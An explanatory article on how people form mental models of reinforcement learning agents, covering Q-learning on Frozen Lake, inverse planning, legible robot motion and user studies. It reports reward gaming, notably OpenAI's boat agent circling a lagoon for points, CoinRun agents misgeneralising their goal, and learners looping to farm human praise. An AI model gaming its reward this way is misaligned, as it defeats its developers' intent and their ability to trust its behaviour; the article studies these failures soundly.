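# How people understand reinforcement learning agents

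## What a learned agent is and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Its developers supply a numerical score, the reward, rather than telling it what to do in each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents have beaten champions at Go and poker, steered balloons through the atmosphere and controlled plasma in fusion reactors.

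A learned agent's behaviour comes out of training, and nobody wrote it down for people to look up. People who play against the agent, work beside it or have to approve its use must form their own idea of what it will do, usually from a small sample of its behaviour and whatever explanation comes with the agent.

### A small game

*Frozen Lake*, a game in the Gymnasium software library for training agents, is small enough to work through by hand. The board is a four-by-four grid. The player starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the bottom right one. Four squares are holes, and stepping into one ends the game.

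The *state* is the agent's situation, which here is the square it occupies. The four *actions* are left, down, right and up. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Falling into a hole carries no penalty, but it ends the agent's chance of earning the 1.

Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, because an agent that only added up its rewards would gain nothing by finishing sooner. The *discounted return* is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward for the next move. With γ at 0.9, the shortest crossing, which takes six moves, is worth 0.9⁵ or about 0.59 at the start. A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of the discounted return from taking a particular action in a particular state. The *policy* is the mapping from states to actions, and the simplest way to get one is to choose the action with the highest Q-value in each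 state.

From the square in the third row and third column, the goal is two moves away, down and then right, so moving down is worth 0.9. Moving left or up adds two moves to the route and is worth 0.9³, about 0.73. Moving right leads into a hole and is worth 0. The agent moves down because that move has the highest value.

It has to learn these numbers first. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule for Q-learning, a standard method:

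Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the state that follows. The learning rate, α, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps from the neighbouring square onto the goal, the value of that step rises to 0.5. If the agent enters that neighbouring square from above in a later game, the move earns no reward, but its value rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the goal in this way until the estimates settle.

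A learning agent must *explore*, which means sometimes trying actions that do not look best. Otherwise it would repeat the first route that worked and learn little about the others. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play a simple strategy game over 30,000 games. Its exploration rate fell from 90 per cent at the start to 10 per cent by the end.

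The numbers so far were easy to interpret because the ice was not slippery. In the game's normal setting, the player goes in the chosen direction a third of the time and slides to one side or the other the rest of the time. The square just below the start has a hole to its right. With the same discount, the best action there is "left", straight into the edge of the board, with a Q-value of about 0.092, against 0.071 for "down". Moving left can only leave the player in place or slide it up or down, whereas moving down carries a one in three chance of sliding into the hole. A spectator who overlooks that risk would think moving left was a mistake.

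The two numbers determine the agent's choice but contain none of that reasoning. Someone with the map can reconstruct it, but in a larger game there may be no such map, and a single Q-value adds together many different gains and losses. Anderson and colleagues also point out that comparing the numbers shows how strongly the agent favours one action, but not the gains and losses behind that preference. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how little this gives a user. One of its comparison conditions used bare Q-values, and an explanation in that condition reported an average of 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. Much of the later research on explanation tries to recover the information that such a number leaves out.

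A programmed agent, by contrast, can cross the lake when it is not slippery by following one rule: move down unless a hole or the edge is below, and otherwise move right. Anyone can trace each move to the part of the rule that produced it. A careful reader can also find a fault without running the program, because in the top right corner the rule would push the player against the edge forever. The agent never reaches that corner from the normal start, so watching it play would not reveal the fault.

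Some learned agents are readable, as programmed ones can be. Saulières lists 54 works in which the learned policy has a form meant to be readable, such as a set of rules or a decision tree, and another 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy. For complex problems, though, developers commonly use neural networks, whose many numerical weights can't be read as rules.

### When the reward and the intention differ

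A person who cannot read an agent's policy may try to understand the agent through its purpose, but that works only if the purpose is what it seems to be. The best-known counterexample is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress along the course.

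The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score was on average 20 per cent higher than human players' scores.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is optimal, and on this account they made circling better than racing. In OpenAI's own account, the points were the game's score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect finishing the race. In both accounts, the agent did well at what it was trained on, but people misunderstood it, including those who had set up its training.

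The boat example is ten years old, but the problem persists. Dharna and colleagues collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved, and argue that today's large pretrained models can make such failures worse. The collection shows that experts still run into these failures, but because it is curated, it can't show how often.

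Strange behaviour is not always a sign of a faulty reward. The same collection describes the second game of the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program that learned partly by playing against itself. AlphaGo's 37th move broke a convention that Go players learn as children, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. A clever discovery and an exploited loophole can look equally odd, so an observer needs to know more about the agent to tell them apart.

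### Mental models and four kinds of understanding

Psychologists call that further knowledge a *mental model*. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) defines this as "a representation of some domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning, and prediction". In an earlier chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman (1983) stressed prediction. He held that people should be able to "run" the model in their heads to anticipate what the system will do.

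Such models need not be correct. Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators and found that they pressed the clear button several times before a new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. This habit saved them from remembering which machines needed it. A thermostat only sets the temperature at which the furnace stops, but Gentner describes householders who think it works like a valve and turn it up high to warm the house faster. People with this belief constantly adjust the dial and waste a good deal of fuel.

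Norman also distinguished the user's mental model from the *conceptual model*, an accurate and complete account of the system, devised by teachers or engineers. A calculator's designer can supply a conceptual model, but the developers of a learned agent can supply only part of one, because they know the reward and the training algorithm but seldom have a full account of the resulting policy. Researchers therefore tend to check people's mental models against something narrower, such as the agent's recorded actions or the reward used in training.

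What counts as a good mental model depends on what the person has to do with it. They may need to *describe* reasonably well how the agent decides, *predict* its next action, *name its goal* (the reward it learned to maximise), or *know when to rely on it* and when to step in. A person can have some of these abilities without others. A spectator who has watched the boat for five minutes can predict its next turn without knowing why it is circling, and someone who has read the scoring rules can name the goal without foreseeing that the boat would circle in the lagoon.

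Experiments have found similar gaps. Anderson and colleagues had 124 people without AI training study their agent for a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants who saw two kinds of explanation together later described the agent's method significantly better than participants who saw none. Yet at three of the decision points, the group with both explanations was the worst at predicting the agent's choice, and the group with none was the best. The researchers attributed this to too much information. Because the game was very simple and built for the study, the result is weak evidence of how common such reversals are, but it shows that people who describe an agent better do not always predict it better.

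More recent work has tested whether people can identify an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four reinforcement learning agents on the arcade game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for losing a life quickly. Given a description of the agent's next action, 100 participants picked the right goal from the list of four 28.7 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. That small margin came largely from the agent that tried to survive, and "survive" was also the participants' most common answer whichever agent they saw.

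The reverse can happen on the slippery lake, where a person can know the goal and still not expect the push to the left. People sometimes get the goal wrong even there. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of people watching an agent learn this kind of game, one observer thought the agent was "trying to avoid the ice".

Deciding when to rely on an agent may require no insight into how it works. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot asked to put a vase on a shelf. The owner can leave the robot to work if it nearly always succeeds, but may watch closely, teach it further or do the job alone if it often fails. The aim is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on the agent where it is reliable and not elsewhere. A track record can help people do this without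 explaining the agent's movements, though it helps less when the task is new.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure each of these abilities. A *self-report measure* asks people to rate their own understanding, confidence, satisfaction or trust. A *behavioural measure* scores what they do, such as whether they predict the next action correctly or intervene at the right moment. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the studies that do involve people commonly use self-report measures. They recommend behavioural tests, including next-action prediction and goal identification, but concede that a next action can be easy to guess and that a goal test requires several agents trained on different rewards. The choice of measure matters because people's ratings of their own understanding did not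 track their accuracy in the Ms. Pacman experiment.

### Learning from reward and learning from demonstration

Much of the evidence about robots concerns machines trained by *imitation learning* rather than reinforcement learning. Developers collect examples of a task done well, often by a person steering the robot remotely, and train a policy to reproduce them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the most direct form, *behaviour cloning*, as learning a mapping from states to actions without explicitly modelling a reward function. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, says this approach is appealing in practice because nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky experimenting in the real world. OpenAI also suggested imitation as a remedy for its boat, since an agent that copied people would head for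 the finish line, as most people do.

A robot trained purely by behaviour cloning has no reward function to name, and it may have no Q-values to display. An observer can still ask what the demonstrators were trying to do, but that question is about people rather than the robot. The robot also tends to fail for a different reason than the boat, which pursued its score too well. A cloned policy can match its examples closely and still fail in a situation they did not include, which is why *Physical AI* (2026) ties success to whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot encounters. Knowing what the demonstrators showed the robot helps people judge when to rely on it.

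In practice, people combine the two methods. Some forms of imitation learning, known as inverse reinforcement learning, infer a reward from the demonstrations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes imitation, often combined with reinforcement learning, as a core part of training the large general-purpose robot models now under development. According to *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), one major branch of reinforcement learning has gradually moved from training robot policies from scratch to adapting existing models. A robot may therefore learn its basic movements from human examples and later refine them using a reward, so a person who correctly identifies that reward will have explained only part of what the robot does.

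## How observers infer goals from behaviour, in theory

People who watch a learned agent often do not know its reward, so they have to infer its goals from its behaviour. They already do this with one another. For example, someone who sees a neighbour run towards a bus stop supposes that the neighbour wants to catch a bus and believes that one is coming.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting behaviour that he called the *intentional stance*. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. Because the stance is a method of prediction, it can work on things without minds. A chess player can expect a computer to protect its queen without believing that the computer wants anything.

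People seem to take this stance towards machines readily. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above and asked them to write about a blue car. The researchers had scripted the scenes, so no learned policy controlled the car. When asked only to describe what the car did, people still used words of purpose, such as "in order to" or "to let", in 38 per cent of their answers. The researchers told half of the participants that the car was self-driving and the rest only that it was a car. Another 382 people rated the explanations and found as much purpose in those about self-driving cars as in the others.

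The 38 per cent may overstate the habit, because the researchers had told the writers where the car was going and asked them why it acted as it did. But raters also favoured explanations that referred to the car's goals, and such references predicted an explanation's rated quality better than references to other traffic or the road layout. Explanations of what would have made the car act differently got lower ratings, although people had preferred that kind in an earlier experiment on a program that checked drivers' blood alcohol against the legal limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a car in traffic as an agent, but don't see a simple rule that way. These ratings only measure how good an explanation seems, so they don't show that explanations in terms of purpose help people predict what a car will do.

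### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the intentional stance into mathematics. Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Their observer reasons in the opposite direction, by imagining how a roughly rational agent would act under each possible goal and favouring the goals that make the observed actions likely. For a learned agent, with a reward function R in place of the goal, the rule is:

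P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × ∏ₜ [ exp(β Q_R(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_R(sₜ, a′)) ]

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the observer assigns to reward R before seeing the agent act. Q_R(s, a) is the Q-value of action a in state s for an agent maximising R. The fraction is the probability that such an agent would choose the observed action, and ∏ multiplies these probabilities over all the observed steps. The observer then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all candidate rewards add up to one. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks its best action. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best one when β is high.

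Suppose someone watches an agent play Ms. Pacman and considers only two possible rewards, one for collecting dots and one for losing a life. Few people would train an agent to lose, so the observer gives "lose a life" a prior probability of 5 per cent and "collect dots" 95 per cent. At each step, the agent can move towards a ghost or away from it. Moving towards the ghost is worth 1 more than moving away if the agent is trying to lose a life, and 1 less if it is collecting dots. With β at 1, a step towards the ghost has a probability of 0.73 under "lose a life" and 0.27 under "collect dots".

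Each such step multiplies the odds of "lose a life" by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Three steps multiply them by about 20, which makes the two rewards about equally likely, and a fourth step raises the probability of "lose a life" to 74 per cent. An observer who thinks the agent is more reliable (β = 2) reaches 74 per cent after two steps.

The same theory explains how an observer predicts the agent's next action. The observer works out how likely the action is under each possible reward, then averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable rewards. In the example, the observer gives a step towards the ghost a 29 per cent chance before the game starts and a 50 per cent chance after three such steps. By then the observer has learned a good deal about the agent's goal but still can't predict its next move with confidence.

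### Whether people use a simpler rule

Hardly anyone does these calculations while watching a game, and people might instead use a simpler rule, such as assuming that the agent wants whatever it is heading for. Baker and colleagues compared that rule with inverse planning in three experiments, in which people watched a dot move through a small maze along paths the researchers had designed. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgements and each account's predictions.

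| What people judged | Participants | Inverse planning (best version) | Latest heading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dot's goal as it moved | 16 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Its goal at an earlier point, looking back | 16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Its route from a new starting point | 23 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The two accounts made nearly the same predictions for most paths in the first experiment. They differed when the dot's latest moves were ambiguous but its earlier ones were not. In some mazes, for example, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to goal B. If the dot went round the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both. They were taking into account that the dot had not used the short cut, which the simple rule leaves out.

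The large gap in the third experiment is weaker evidence for inverse planning than its size suggests. A rule based on the dot's latest heading has no natural way to predict a route from a different starting point, so the researchers had to extend it before they could test it. Inverse planning also had the advantage of being tested in several versions. The version that fitted best in the first two experiments allowed the dot to change its goal, while the best-fitting version in the third allowed it to make a stop on the way.

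The experimental setup also helped the theory. The researchers told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, and in the first two experiments they marked the possible goals with letters. Participants therefore didn't have to work out whether the dot was an agent or, in those two experiments, which goals it might have. These are often the hard parts with a learned agent. The experiments are good evidence that people consider the whole path and the alternatives to it, at least in simple mazes. They cannot show that anyone multiplies probabilities, because a formula can match average ratings without describing how any individual thinks.

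### Why the inference can fail for learned agents

A learned agent may not be roughly rational, as the theory assumes, most obviously while it is still exploring. The formula allows for mistakes but treats serious ones as rarer than minor ones, whereas a common method of exploration picks actions at random, regardless of their consequences. An observer who expects a reliable agent can then badly misjudge its goal. In the Ms. Pacman example, with β at 5, one random step towards a ghost raises the probability the observer assigns to the goal "lose a life" from 5 per cent to 89 per cent.

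Incomplete training can similarly lead observers to see a purpose where there is none. When an agent on the frozen lake has reached the goal only once, a single move has a value above zero, and in every other position the moves are tied. Any pattern in how the agent moves from those positions comes from how the program breaks ties.

The observer must also supply the Q-values, using only what a person sees and knows. On the slippery lake, that may not include the sliding. The agent's inputs can also differ from a person's. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a maze game that rewarded it for opening chests with keys. The agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen. A person would recognise these as a count of the keys already collected, but the agent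 had learned from raw pixels.

Many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) called *degeneracy*. Even a perfect observer watching a perfect agent would face it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Watching for longer does not remove the problem, because the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) points out.

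Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so an observer loses nothing by confusing the two versions. The ambiguity matters when two rewards favour the same actions in every situation the observer has seen but different actions elsewhere. Allowing complicated goals makes this worse because, as Baker and colleagues note, an observer can explain any path by supposing that each bend was an intermediate goal. People therefore need some preference for simple goals, but the simplest goal that fits the behaviour may not be the one the agent has learned.

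### When the agent has learned a different goal

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

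They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than its reward. The boat racer in the previous section scored highly on a badly chosen reward, whereas this agent scored poorly on a reward that matched what its developers intended.

Watching the training levels could not have revealed the problem, because an agent trying to get the coin would make the same moves there as one trying to go right. After each level, the observer multiplies the probabilities of both goals by the same number, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior. Anyone who has played such games would probably favour the coin. That answer correctly names the training reward but wrongly predicts what the agent does once the coin is moved. A test of goal identification that counts the training reward as the right answer can therefore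 give full marks to someone who misunderstands the agent.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. The researchers settled this by making the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. An explanation based on those estimates would have been wrong about the agent's goal.

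Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to learn in the altered levels without receiving any reward there. Observers can apply the idea behind the first two results by watching the agent in situations where the candidate goals call for different actions.

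Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate whether the intentional stance fits an agent. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it had some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy that had none. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for now it is more useful for defining the problem than for solving it.

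### Behaviour chosen for the observer

Developers can make goals easier to infer by choosing what the observer sees. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, applied this idea to robots, again assuming that observers expect efficient action. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what people expect when they know the goal, and *legible* if people who do not know the goal can work it out early. The two can conflict, because the most efficient movement may leave the goal unclear until late.

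*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses a formula from this line of work:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − C(best route from here to G)) / exp(−C(best route from the start to G))

C is the cost of a path, which in that paper is its length. The formula gives a goal G a higher probability if the path so far has been a small detour on the way to it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

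Suppose two cups are four units ahead of a robot's hand, one a unit to the left and the other a unit to the right, and an observer initially thinks the hand is equally likely to be reaching for either. If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, the observer puts the probability that this cup is the goal at 61 per cent when the hand is halfway there. If the hand first moves right until the cup is directly ahead of it, the probability after the same distance travelled is 68 per cent, and the whole route is only about 3 per cent longer.

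Under this formula, an even wider swing would make the goal even clearer. However, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration made the goal significantly easier to recognise only up to a limit, beyond which the movement confused people and they became less confident of what the robot was doing. One likely reason is that a very odd path makes people think of goals that the formula does not include.

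These robots planned their movements, but later researchers have made learned movements legible too. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a model whose motion can be adjusted from ambiguous through predictable to legible. Models of this kind usually learn from demonstrations rather than from reward. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), other researchers have used reinforcement learning to make motion more legible. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible motion helped people understand a robot's intent and also increased their trust and comfort, though trust and comfort are not evidence of understanding.

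Legible motion can show which cup a robot is reaching for, but to predict how a car will drive in new traffic, people need some idea of how it trades safety against speed. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to teach people that trade-off through well-chosen examples. Their simulated car maximised a weighted sum of features, including its distance from another car and its acceleration. The researchers set the weights by hand, and the car computed its best path instead of learning by trial and error. A program then searched 21,216 traffic scenes for those that would best reveal the weights.

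The best scenes to show depend on how the observer reasons. An exact observer, who rejects any weights under which the car's path is not the best one, needed only one scene. People cannot tell the best path from one that is slightly worse, so the researchers also modelled approximate observers. In the most successful model, the observer rejected weights only if the best path under those weights was clearly different from the path the car took.

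The researchers showed the chosen scenes to people online, then asked them which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. They analysed results from 161 participants, using scores that reflected both answers and confidence. Participants scored significantly better after seeing the scenes chosen for the best approximate observer than after seeing the single scene chosen for the exact observer (p = 0.025). This result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers used the same participants' results to pick the best of five approximate models and to test it.

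At first, the chosen scenes did not significantly beat eight random ones, partly because of how people generalised. If they had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to think it would always merge in front, and they did worse on the missing case than if they had seen no merging at all. When the researchers added scenes so that every strategy appeared at least once, the chosen set did beat the random one, but only narrowly (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

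An observer inferring weights would not make that mistake, since a car that cuts in when there is room may still brake when there is not. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may learn the policy directly, as a habit for each kind of situation, or may first guess the car's strategy and then its exact path. Either method would be simpler than inverse planning, but a person using it would need to see exceptions as well as typical behaviour.

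## What people say when they watch or teach a learning agent

Most of the experiments so far gave people a short list of goals or routes to choose from. When people answer in their own words, they say much more about an agent, and they attribute things to it that its designers didn't build in. Teaching also reveals what people think of an agent, because their feedback depends on how they think it learns.

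### Watching an agent learn

*Can you see how I learn?*, by researchers at two Dutch universities, reports two studies in which people watched an agent learn but could not influence it. Teachers change an agent's behaviour as they teach it, which makes it hard to separate their understanding of the agent from their effect on it.

In the first study, nine people, five of whom had some knowledge of reinforcement learning, watched videos of an agent learning Frozen Lake by Q-learning. The agent was *tabular*, meaning it stored a separate Q-value for every move in every square. The researchers asked everyone to imagine teaching the agent and to think aloud, with prompts such as "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?" From 264 statements they drew four recurring themes: the agent's goals (23 mentions), its knowledge (36), how it made decisions (50) and how it learned (18). These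 mentions add up to slightly less than half of the statements.

Some of the goals people inferred were invented, such as reaching the exit "as safely as possible" when the reward contained nothing about safety. Assuming this goal still helps people predict many of the agent's moves, since a well-trained agent avoids holes because falling in ends the game. Their predictions will be wrong when the agent has to choose between a short, risky route and a long, safe one, because an agent that discounts later rewards will accept some risk to arrive sooner.

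The second study was larger and preregistered. The researchers recruited 34 people online and showed them two simulated robots. One, a cleaning robot, was the same kind of Q-learning agent on a redrawn Frozen Lake, with vases in place of holes and two patches of dirt worth an extra point each. The other was a robot arm that had to push a box of medicine across a table. It learned through DDPG, a reinforcement learning method that uses neural networks to control continuous movement. Its reward depended on distance, with a bonus of 1,000 for delivering the box.

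Each robot appeared in three videos, from early, middle and late in its training. After each video, participants estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and wrote an answer about each of the four themes. That produced 816 answers, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements and sorted into four groups per theme.

| Theme | What people attributed to the robot | Example |
|---|---|---|
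| Goals | Completing the task; doing it well; learning about the surroundings; no goal | "to clean the room efficiently" |
| Knowledge | Of the task; of how to carry it out; of the surroundings; none | "it has learned what furniture is" |
| Decision making | Undirected; based on experience; based on expected outcomes; none | "mostly moves at random" |
| Learning mechanisms | Exploring; feedback; reasoning; none | "the robot learns by practicing" |

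Participants rated all four themes as relevant at every stage, and more relevant as training went on. This only weakly confirms the themes, because the questionnaire asked about each one by name, so the answers were almost bound to fit. The changes within the themes are more informative. Early on, people often wrote that the robot lacked knowledge or that its goal was to learn about its surroundings. By the last video, both statements had almost disappeared, although the questions were the same each time.

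People also followed the robots' progress fairly well. Their estimates rose from video to video, which is unsurprising because the clips came from successive stages of training. But they also thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, and the robots' rewards followed the same pattern. The researchers show this in a chart but give no figure for how closely the estimates matched the rewards.

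People described goals that were not part of a robot's reward, even though the researchers had explained each robot's objectives and rewards before the videos. One goal they attributed to the arm was to "safely place it across the table for the patient", but the reward measured distance and delivery and had no term for safety. The story about a patient who needed medicine probably encouraged such answers.

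The wording of the questions may also have influenced the answers. The second study dropped the word "brain" and replaced the game's elf with a plain robot icon, but it still asked what goals and knowledge the robot had, which presupposes that it had some. One researcher sorted most of the statements. Senior colleagues reviewed the scheme and 26 people checked it at a workshop, but nobody measured whether independent coders would sort the statements the same way. Of the 34 participants, 26 were men, which the researchers consider an important limitation because men and women differ in how readily they attribute human qualities to machines.

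### What players and commentators want to know

In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies in real time across a large map, so viewers can't see everything that happens as they can in Frozen Lake, which fits on one screen. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, asked ten pairs of experienced players to watch a 16-minute recording and make sense of one player's decisions. The researchers told the pairs that this player was an AI, but both players were human professionals, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough. The study therefore shows how people look for information about a player they have been told is an AI, but not whether they can understand an agent that learned to play.

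The pairs asked each other 202 questions, 148 about what was happening and only 21 about why a player had or hadn't done something. Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the questions, but "what" questions made up about 73 per cent of theirs and of everyone else's. Earlier research on simpler systems had found that people mostly wanted to know why. Here, about half of the "why" questions came up when something unexpected happened, and pairs who saw only standard play asked none.

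The players had good reason to concentrate on the facts, because they often missed them. Most pairs considered building a new base important, but only one pair noted all eight times it happened in the recording. Fighting, or the prospect of it, usually distracted them. Some even missed a new base a minute and a half into the game, when there were only 13 objects to watch. They also stopped noting scouting once the battles began, though they had called it critical.

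Professional commentators have a similar emphasis. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,024 explanations from the commentary on ten tournament games, again between human players. Commentators described what was happening in 595 of them and what might happen next in 376. They said why a player had done something in 27 and why a player had not done something in 6. The researchers suggest that "why" explanations may be rare because a knowledgeable audience is seldom surprised, and because connecting the present to earlier events takes time while the game moves on.

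Commentators often implied a reason by stating a rule. One said that a player facing four enemy units had to produce more fighters and therefore fewer workers, which explained the shortage of workers without going back over the game. Commentators also checked what players knew by switching to a player's view of the map, and 29 of the 36 switches were to assess scouting. Someone watching a learned agent similarly needs to know what it can detect.

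These studies are almost a decade old, and none used a learned agent. The same research group later trained an agent for the simple strategy game that Anderson and colleagues used in their experiment. The older studies still suggest why explaining single decisions may not be enough in a complex game, where people may not have noticed the decision being explained.

### Teaching with rewards

A wrong idea about an agent does more harm when the person who holds it is teaching the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people's rewards work like those a learning algorithm expects. Participants taught Sophie, a simulated reinforcement learning robot in a computer-game kitchen, by controlling its reward.

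People wanted to direct Sophie as well as judge it, so they used some rewards to hint at what it should do next. A standard algorithm credits a reward to the action just taken, so a hint about the next step can strengthen the wrong behaviour. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, an agent learned faster and better when its design made use of people's teaching habits. The project also recommended that an agent show what it intends to do, for example through its gaze. Later robots have extended this idea by explaining what they have learned.

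*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a teacher can use a reward: as an incentive, expecting the learner to want more of it, or as a message that the last action was correct. Both uses produce the same result when there is only one action to learn. When a task has several steps, rewards meant as messages can create a *positive reward cycle*, a loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward.

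In their main task, people taught a virtual dog to walk home without trampling the garden. The dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The path goes up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner, and the other four squares are garden. The researchers scored a scolding as −0.5, praise as 0.5 and a biscuit as 1. Suppose the teacher praises each correct step and scolds each wrong one:

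| Step | The dog's move | Feedback | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Right, to the square beside the house | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Down through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Left, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog has returned to the start with a gain of 1 and can go round again. If it goes into the house from the square next to the house, it gets a biscuit worth 1 and the day's training ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever from that square is worth about 16, so a dog that maximises its reward never goes in. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling is worth about 0.95, which is less than the biscuit, so the dog goes in. The loop is a problem only for learners that give enough weight to future rewards.

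A learner that treats feedback as a message avoids this problem. It takes praise to mean that the path is right and scolding to mean that the garden is wrong, so it walks home. The reward-maximising dog instead keeps collecting rewards, like OpenAI's boat in the lagoon, except that the dog's rewards come from a person.

People create these loops readily. In the first experiment, 39 participants gave feedback on 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. Their average feedback for the six steps in the table added up to +1.20. Thirty-five of them thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four helpings of praise to nothing at all, so they could not have assumed that dogs would dislike this mix of feedback. Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one loop that would be rewarding overall by their own account of what dogs like.

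About as many people rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, instead of marking each action as right or wrong. That creates an even easier loop, since the dog can earn rewards by walking back and forth. The researchers suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or may have expected the dog to understand that all path squares were alike.

A later experiment replaced the scripted dogs with real learning algorithms. In it, 180 people each trained one of six versions over ten short game days. Four versions maximised reward and two treated feedback as a message. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as a message learned to finish the walk consistently. A simulated teacher that gave its reward mainly for reaching the house succeeded with every version, so the other four were able to learn the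 task. The human teachers did not reduce their praise for the earlier steps when a dog exploited it. The same broad pattern appeared with dogs that never explored at random and with learners drawn as children.

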